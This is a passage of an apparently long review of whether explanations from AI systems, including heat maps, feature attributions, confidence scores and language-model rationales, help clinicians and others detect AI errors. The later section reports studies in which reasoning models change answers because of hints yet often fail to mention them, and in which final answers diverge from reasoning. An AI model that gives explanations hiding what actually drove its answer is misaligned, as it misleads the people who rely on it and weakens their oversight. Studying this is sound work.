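This explanation raises accuracy by one point and lowers error detection by fifteen. It would look like a small success in a study that reported only accuracy, but it fails by the standard of effective control because people have become worse at recognising when the system is wrong.

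The override rate for wrong advice should also be compared with the rate for right advice, because people may override some wrong recommendations by luck. Someone who rejected 60% of all recommendations at random would reject about 60% of the wrong ones. In the example, people without explanations override 60% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice, a gap of 45 points. People with explanations override 45% and 10%, a gap of 35 points, so they are more compliant and less able to tell right advice from wrong.

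Under this formula, error detection can fall without lowering the accuracy of final decisions if people also accept more right recommendations. In this example, right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so a 5-point rise in a_R offsets a rise of up to 20 points in a_W. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same 5 points would offset a rise of up to 95 points, almost a complete loss of error detection. When a system is more accurate, the accuracy of final decisions is therefore a weaker indication of whether people are still checking its recommendations.

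If the system were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would reduce accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. An explanation can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, even though people respond to it in the same way. Researchers often show participants more errors than the system would normally make. The hotel-review system was right on 86% of reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, because they needed enough errors to study. The resulting accuracy figures do not predict what would happen with the system's normal error rate.

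A hospital that takes a_R and a_W from an experiment and inserts its own value for p may get a misleading result, because people's behaviour may change with the error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. A doctor who sees an error in every second case has more reason to check than one who sees an error once a week.

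Identical gains in accuracy can come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right in 70% of cases and people who follow half of its advice at random, which makes them right half the time. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, so they reject every error. Another makes them follow 90%, including all of the wrong advice. Both explanations raise their accuracy to 60%.

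### What explanations add on average

The largest body of pooled evidence on explanations is about accuracy. Haag's meta-analysis averages the results of 33 studies of classification tasks, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The studies come from 27 articles published between 2020 and 2024. Some tasks resemble professional work, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. In others, participants decided whether a mushroom was edible, spotted rotten strawberries or guessed which city a street photograph showed.

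People who received advice with explanations did considerably better than people who had no support (standardized difference 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations, however, because only the first group received advice. The difference was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) when the comparison group received the same kind of advice without explanations.

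A standardized difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose people get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 is then about one point, or one more right decision in roughly a hundred, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 also means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A difference of 0.52 would be about six points.

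One more right decision in a hundred could be worthwhile in a screening programme with a million patients, since showing explanations often takes few resources. But accuracy also rose by one point in the worked example, where error detection got much worse. Haag pooled only accuracy, so we cannot tell from the average whether people caught more errors or just followed more of the right advice.

The estimate may also be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from an unclear method of assigning people to groups or from selective reporting of results. In the comparison with plain advice, the average effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in studies at low risk. The low-risk result was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The low-risk label was not especially strict, because it included studies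 whose only weakness was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance. The low-risk studies make a large average benefit to accuracy unlikely, but they do not prove that explanations have no effect.

No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, differences well within what chance could produce. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. Counterfactuals might, for instance, suit someone learning how a system behaves but add little to a quick yes-or-no decision. This remains a hypothesis because the meta-analysis did not measure fit. The meta-analysis also had no category for written rationales, and its results may not carry over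 to explanations from current language models.

The results varied from study to study, but less than this hypothesis might suggest. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation disappeared and the average stayed about the same, at 0.10. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag cites, also found a small effect of explanations over plain advice, though it was not statistically significant. In short classification tasks, then, explanations usually improve accuracy slightly or not at all.

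### When the system alone would do better

People who receive advice can also be compared with the system alone. In the worked example, the system alone is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people override 12 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones, so they are also right in 80 cases. With explanations, they override 8 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so they are right in 81. People improve on the system only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong can be expected, at best, to match the system, and only if they follow all of its advice.

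Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (standardized difference −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

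This casts doubt on the assumption that a person who can see the system's reasons will correct its mistakes. It does not justify removing the doctor, who may also be needed for accountability or to consider the patient's wishes. But if the doctor is there mainly to catch errors, the hospital needs evidence that the doctor catches more errors than they introduce.

### Reviews of studies with clinicians

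Most participants in the pooled experiments were not professionals. The descriptions in Haag's appendix mention a medical population in only one of the 33 studies. Two reviews focus on health professionals, but neither calculates an average effect.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, usually measured as accuracy. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no difference and two found that explanations reduced it. These results don't support the idea that explanations reliably help clinicians, although this count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the studies that found no difference may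 have been too small to detect one.

Some of the studies also reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept right advice in two studies and wrong advice in three. Two of those three were among the five studies in which overall performance improved, so the worked example's pattern of higher accuracy with more accepted errors has also occurred among clinicians. In two studies, however, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust or understanding. Jackson and colleagues consider this desirable because it could make clinicians less likely to accept the advice.

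Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. Most of the research used surveys or simulated settings, and just two studies observed clinicians in real practice. In 12 studies, the researchers simulated the AI. This let them control when its advice was wrong, but the explanations may differ from those a real model would produce.

The other review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), examined trust and found ten studies in a search that ended in March 2023. Trust rose with explanations in five studies, did not change significantly in three, and could rise or fall in two, depending on factors such as how clear and coherent the explanation was. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The samples ranged from two physicians to 295, and several studies only asked clinicians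 to rate their own trust or confidence.

Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that trust can be misplaced, so these results do not show whether explanations helped clinicians make better decisions. The review is better evidence about whether clinicians will welcome explanations than about whether explanations keep them in control.

### What the averages hide

An average effect close to zero can mean that explanations do very little, or that they have several effects that cancel out. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice can help distinguish these possibilities.

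In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher overall score therefore does not show that people got better at catching errors, as the paper itself cautions.

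In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than those who saw feature attributions (relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher). They also gave up correct judgments for wrong advice more often than participants who saw no explanation (relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower). These ranges are wide, so the size of both effects is very uncertain. Such opposing effects could partly explain why examples had no clear average effect on accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis.

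Explanations may even have opposing effects on the same person's reliance on wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to classify prices with the help of AI, with or without a feature attribution. Participants who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right judgment for wrong advice. But they also tended to consider the system more competent and to assign it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes went together with following wrong advice more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the attitudes, so the experiment gives weaker evidence about the effects of the attitudes than about the effects of the explanations.

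Averages can also hide differences between cases. An explanation might help a doctor notice a wrong entry in a patient's record, as MYCIN's answers could, but not help them notice that the model has misread an image. If most cases in an experiment contain the second kind of error, the average effect will be close to zero even though the explanation works well for the first. Knowing which errors an explanation helps doctors find would be more useful to a hospital than knowing the average effect.

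Finally, it is uncertain how far results from lay people apply to professionals. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In the hotel-review experiment, participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They had little knowledge to help them check the highlighted words, and a wrong answer cost them a 12-cent bonus. A radiologist has years of experience to check a heat map against and far more reason to check it, so explanations might be more useful to professionals than the average of 0.09 suggests. But a radiologist also catches many errors without an explanation, which leaves fewer for the explanation to reveal.

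## Do explanations help professionals catch the system's errors?

An American trial reported clinicians' results separately for a standard model and for one with planted errors. The explanations should have helped clinicians catch the errors, because the heat maps revealed them.

### Heat maps that lit up the wrong part of the X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer meet the body's needs. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways)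 was to be a cause.

The first two cases were a baseline without AI. In the next six, a model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see only the scores. A map appeared whenever a score exceeded 50, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

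Three of the six cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased on one diagnosis. Another copy of the registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the biased model. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

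An attentive reader could have spotted the model's bias on the heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the collar bones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs, because the model had learned to predict age, which bone density indicates. The researchers presented the model's output as a pneumonia score. They expected the maps to help clinicians recover some of the accuracy they had lost.

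Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives the following accuracy.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline for all clinicians) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The researchers estimated the maps' benefit at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not distinguishable from zero. The interval is consistent with slight harm or with recovering almost two thirds of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The maps' apparent benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points, may also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the gains overlap heavily (0.5 to 5.2 points without maps and 2.0 to 6.9 with them).

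The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss in accuracy without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. One would expect this error if clinicians followed an inflated score, and heat maps did little to prevent it.

In this trial, several conditions for overriding the model were met. The maps showed that the model was using irrelevant regions, the clinicians had the rest of the patient's information to compare with the advice, and they were free to disagree. They must have failed to read the map, understand it, make the comparison or act on it, but the trial's results cannot show which. Jabbour suspects that they did not understand the map. A clinician may see bright collar bones without realising that the model has ignored the lungs. Clinicians may also expect heat maps to be imprecise, and the results of Chapagai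 and colleagues give them some reason to.

A smaller experiment also found little benefit from heat maps, though it did not examine wrong advice separately. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

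### Feature attributions and the choice of a drug

Treatment choice tests feature attributions differently, because they can name facts that the doctor can check in the patient's record. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made one recommendation in three wrong. For example, they recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although the drug is a poor choice for such patients according to guidelines.

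The advice came with one of four things:

- no explanation
- a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature attribution, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history
- relevant rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

Five experienced specialists had rated every drug for every patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The table gives the clinicians' average scores on this scale. Without advice, they averaged 0.357.

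| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature attribution | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

With wrong advice, clinicians scored lowest when they also saw a feature attribution. Their score was 0.036 lower than with wrong advice and no explanation, which is the fair comparison, but this difference was not significant. The experiment is often cited as evidence that explanations do harm because the score was significantly lower than without any advice. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the averages are imprecise (margin of error about 0.05 either way). The experiment provides no evidence that feature attributions helped clinicians reject wrong advice, and it does not establish that they made clinicians' decisions worse.

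Prescribing rules resemble the "support knowledge" that MYCIN's explanations lacked, because they give a medical reason that a clinician can check against the patient's case. They had the best score when the advice was wrong, but this could also be chance.

The clinicians also made little use of correct advice. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667, while clinicians who saw its advice scored 0.356, about the same as without it. Even those who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug only 34% of the time. Clinicians were not significantly less confident after wrong advice than without advice (an average of 3.62 versus 3.67 out of 5), so their confidence did not help them notice the errors.

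"Wrong" in this experiment means that the specialists disagreed, and psychiatrists can reasonably differ over antidepressants. In intensive care, the right answer can be even less certain. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each of 16 patients, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a feature attribution.

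AI advice without an explanation shifted the average fluid prescription by 90 millilitres per hour compared with no advice, and advice with a feature attribution shifted it by 85 millilitres per hour. Both versions shifted the vasopressor dose by the same amount. The explanation did not make the advice noticeably more influential. Nobody knows the best dose for such a patient, so the experiment cannot show whether the doctors followed good suggestions and resisted bad ones.

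How useful doctors found the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the system's advice. Some doctors said the variables in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. An implausible variable could mean the model is faulty, or it could reflect a real pattern that doctors have not noticed, and a feature attribution does not help a doctor tell which.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

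Heat maps and feature attributions are local explanations, which concern a single recommendation. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types for chest X-rays with 220 doctors from radiology, internal medicine and emergency medicine. According to *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, a report on the trade site AuntMinnie, each doctor read eight cases with advice from a simulated assistant that performed about as well as an expert. The global explanations consisted of similar images from previous cases.

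The type of explanation affected the doctors' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect. When hospitals choose between two types of explanation, they should therefore be careful about relying on which one doctors prefer or find more helpful. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that radiologists should know these pitfalls and stay mindful of their diagnostic patterns, but doctors will find it hard to correct for an influence they do not notice.

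Comparing local and global explanations cannot show that either is better than advice without an explanation. The kind that leads to better decisions when the system is right may also make the system's mistakes more convincing.

### Confidence scores

Many researchers count a confidence score as an explanation because it shows how sure the system is, although it does not show why the system reached a recommendation. If the system is wrong more often when its score is low, a doctor can look for errors by checking low-scoring recommendations first. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, a similar measure separated right flags from wrong ones better than heat maps did, but still not well.

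*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested confidence scores with 28 US clinicians who work with breast cancer, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then in four rounds with increasingly detailed advice. The advice came from a real model with an accuracy of 81%, and the researchers left its mistakes in place instead of planting errors.

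| Round | What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with the first AI round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's diagnosis | 73.6% (reference) |
| 2 | Also a probability for each diagnosis | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| 3 | Also the suspected location of the tumour | −7.3 points |
| 4 | Also areas of high and low confidence within that location | −6.8 points |

Accuracy was higher in every round with AI than without it, but the gain was smaller when explanations showed the tumour's location. The explanations may have caused this drop, but so could fatigue or harder images, because all clinicians went through the rounds in the same order. Simple overreliance seems an unlikely cause, since clinicians agreed with the system less in the last round than in the first. The system was right more often than they were, so rejecting more of its advice may have led to more wrong answers.

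*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), the researchers' second paper on these clinicians, compares images according to the system's confidence. It concludes that confidence scores of 90% or more led to overreliance and lower accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. Accuracy was only 1.5 points lower with these high scores than with no score (p = 0.020), and the paper does not report results for right and wrong advice separately, so it does not measure overreliance directly. High scores also did not significantly raise trust or agreement.

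There may also be an error in the reported statistics. The paper reports a much larger fall of 8.7 points for low scores as non-significant (p = 0.675). The two p-values imply that one estimate was about thirty times as precise as the other, which is hard to believe for two similar groups of images. Swapping the p-values makes the estimates almost equally precise. If they were swapped by mistake, high scores had no detectable effect on accuracy, and clinicians did worse on images with low confidence scores, perhaps because those images were harder.

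The effects of low scores on behaviour are clearer. When the system's score was low, clinicians trusted and agreed with it less, and they took longer to decide. This response is appropriate if low scores do indicate more errors.

Confidence scores had less effect in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015), an early exploratory study. Seven primary care practitioners and a nurse practitioner used a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Seeing the system's confidence only slightly affected their trust and reliance. A fuller account of the facts behind a diagnosis raised trust but led to overreliance, while a shorter account made participants doubt the system and reject correct suggestions. These results suggest a trade-off, but eight participants are too few to show how common it is.

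Even a well-designed score cannot help professionals catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased models gave high scores to false diagnoses, and every clinician who saw the models' predictions also saw those scores. A doctor who checked only low-scoring recommendations would have missed the errors that the researchers had planted.

### When people can see the whole model

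An interpretable model should avoid some of these problems, because users can see the whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers (the clear model), and others saw only the prediction (the black box). The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could cause differences between the groups.

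The researchers found a weakness in the model and chose apartments to exploit it. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The model therefore predicted $700,000 more for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than for one of the same size with a single bathroom. Participants who saw the clear model had all the information they needed to notice that this difference was absurd.

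The clear model with two features helped people understand the system, since they could predict its outputs more accurately. But they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a clear model corrected its inflated price less than people who saw the black box. This happened in both experiments, the first with 1,250 participants and the second with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. Judging by the test statistics, the effects were fairly small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

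In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. They suspect that the visible numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartments.

The experiments show that people can get better at understanding a model while getting worse at noticing unusual cases. This matters for professionals because Rudin and others recommend interpretable models for decisions such as bail and sentencing. A judge may understand a risk score perfectly and still overlook that the defendant is unlike the people the model was built for.

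The result may not apply to professionals, however. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment before looking at any model, and an experienced doctor often recognises an unusual patient in the same way. The participants had little such knowledge and were paid the same however well they did. They also gave a price, so they could partly adjust the model's estimate, whereas a judge or doctor often has to accept or reject a recommendation. An experiment with professionals would have to use errors that are unusual by their standards, and the medical studies described here tested opaque or simulated systems.

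### How closely do these experiments resemble practice?

Almost all of the evidence comes from written cases or sets of images. A hospital doctor who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or see whether the treatment works. These options could expose errors that participants had no way of catching. But hospital doctors also have interruptions, other patients and less time, which could make it harder to study a heat map. Researchers could therefore underestimate or overestimate how many errors clinicians catch.

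Simulations can come closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis by examining a mannequin and reading its data while an experimenter played the nurse. The researchers had classified the AI's suggestions as safe or unsafe, and when they tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the ratings matched theirs. Classifying suggestions this way lets researchers study error detection even when nobody knows the single best dose.

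Researchers also plant far more errors than a hospital would normally accept. Half of the AI-assisted cases in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model, and a third of the recommendations in the antidepressant study were wrong. Such high error rates can make participants more watchful, so the experiments may overestimate how well professionals catch rare errors. But participants also had little chance to learn a system's weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the product of a different model to stop clinicians from forming a general view of the system's accuracy. A doctor who uses one system for a year might learn that it overdiagnoses pneumonia in old patients, whether or not it shows heat maps.

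Training might also change the results. Participants in the heat map trial were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and took part through an online survey. They were generalists, who may understand such explanations less well than other clinicians. Clinicians can easily mistake a heat map for a picture of where the disease is. With practice, they might learn to treat a highlighted collar bone as a warning that the system may be wrong. In the trial, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the system's errors when they lacked such practice, as many doctors do when a hospital introduces a new system.

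Most of these experiments used image classifiers, simple formulas or simulated advice. Nagendran and colleagues instead used a dosing system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Newer models may make fewer or different errors, which would change how often professionals need to catch a mistake but would not by itself make a heat map easier to interpret.

### When explanations did expose errors

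In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used explanations to find the system's mistakes. They were determining how far a cancer had spread, using scans that combine anatomy with metabolic activity. One type of explanation let them compare the system's finding for each lesion with the scan, and their confidence in the system fell when they noticed local errors. But this explanation did not show how the system had combined the lesions into a stage, so it was little help with mistakes in that step. A more abstract explanation lowered confidence when radiologists detected errors in the overall decision, although they found it hard to interpret.

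Radiologists most trusted a third type of explanation, which followed clinical reasoning. Their trust does not show that it is the best type for catching errors, since familiar reasoning can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. These findings come from interviews, so they show how explanations can reveal a mistake but not how often radiologists would have missed it without them.

The lesion-by-lesion explanation worked because the radiologist could directly check its claim that there was a tumour in a particular spot. Doctors could also directly check MYCIN's explanations, but they can't do this with a heat map over the whole heart or a list that gives the patient's age a large weight.

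Explanations have also exposed errors when people were inspecting a model rather than treating a patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. Inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The visit does indicate that a patient is dying, but the model could predict wrongly in a hospital where priests visit at other times. Researchers also combined heat maps with other methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest images.

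People who inspect a model are looking for faults and have time to compare many cases. They would easily notice if the heat maps highlighted the bones in image after image. A clinician sees one map for one patient, and may reasonably take highlighted bones for a quirk of that image. The heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues might therefore have worked well as a test before the hospital bought the system, even though they gave clinicians who used it no detectable protection against its errors.

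## Do written explanations from language models work differently?

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale gives reasons that doctors can check against the case, so they should be able to find some errors with it, as they could with MYCIN's explanations. But a language model generates its explanation as new text, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

### How a language model writes its reasons

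A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes explanations the same way, so it matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

When a system chooses an answer before explaining it, the explanation has to fit that answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used such a system for chest X-rays. A classifier chose a finding, and a text generator trained on radiology reports then wrote a reason for it, even when the finding was wrong.

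If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text from which the model calculates that answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, and it often makes answers more accurate. However, users may not see the original steps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries. A doctor who reads a model's "reasoning" may therefore be seeing the original steps, a summary of them, or a justification written afterwards.

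All three read like arguments, because they move from observations to a conclusion in the language a human expert would use. Palod and colleagues suspect that training strengthens this effect, since developers reward models for responses that people like. The text can be just as fluent when the conclusion is wrong.

### How faithful is the stated reasoning?

Researchers often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

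Something similar could happen in a hospital if a referral note says "pneumonia?" and the model adopts this suggestion, but its rationale mentions only a shadow on the lung. The doctor would mistake the rationale for an independent second opinion when it largely repeats the referral note.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate was only 53.9% for the hints most like the referral note, which played on a model's tendency to agree with other people. Young cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025.

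The percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. The tests also used exam questions and models released by early 2026, so they do not show how faithful the newest commercial models are when advising a doctor.

The answer that users see can be less informative than the reasoning behind it. In a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint given to the model, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had led a model to a wrong answer and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning in Young's test, yet its reasoning and answers diverged 92.5% of the time.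 If a hospital showed doctors only the final answer from such a model, they could miss the most useful warning, which may appear only in the reasoning.

An unfaithful rationale, like an unfaithful heat map, can still help a doctor who compares it with the case. But the doctor cannot discover an unstated influence, such as the referral note, by checking the stated reasons.

### An experiment with 101 radiologists

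*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these explanations with specialists. The study included 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

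The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI support. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a bare diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
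| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | 15 | 13 (first diagnosis) | 16 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only step-by-step reasoning was significantly better than no support. It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). GPT-4 sometimes added a brief reason to the bare diagnosis or paraphrased the case, so the comparison with the bare diagnosis is partly between long and short explanations.

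Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, likewise says that step-by-step explanations help doctors evaluate recommendations critically. If so, the explanations help doctors detect errors, which heat maps failed to do.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

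Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its diagnoses, so the step-by-step advice was correct in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases could have raised their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points. The explanation would then account for less than three of the 7.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

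Spitzer and colleagues also report how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
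| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice about as often as a bare diagnosis (30.4% and 30.6%), so there is no sign that the reasoning helped them catch more errors. The step-by-step format appears better for catching errors only when compared with the list.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis but explained it incorrectly, radiologists agreed with 94.0% of the diagnoses in the step-by-step format and 81.2% in the bare format. Someone who finds a mistake in the reasoning should become more doubtful, so the reasoning seems to have made the diagnoses more convincing despite its mistakes. This improved accuracy because the diagnoses were right, but the same response would be harmful if they were wrong.

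These comparisons are uncertain because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some may have been easier to spot than others. The figures for wrong advice come from only four cases in the step-by-step format, five in the bare format and seven in the list format. The radiologists also gave no judgment before they saw the advice, so a matching diagnosis does not prove that they relied on GPT-4.

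To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list, compared with 77.6% without support. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage over the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also provides little evidence about error detection because, with accuracy this high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of the included cases.

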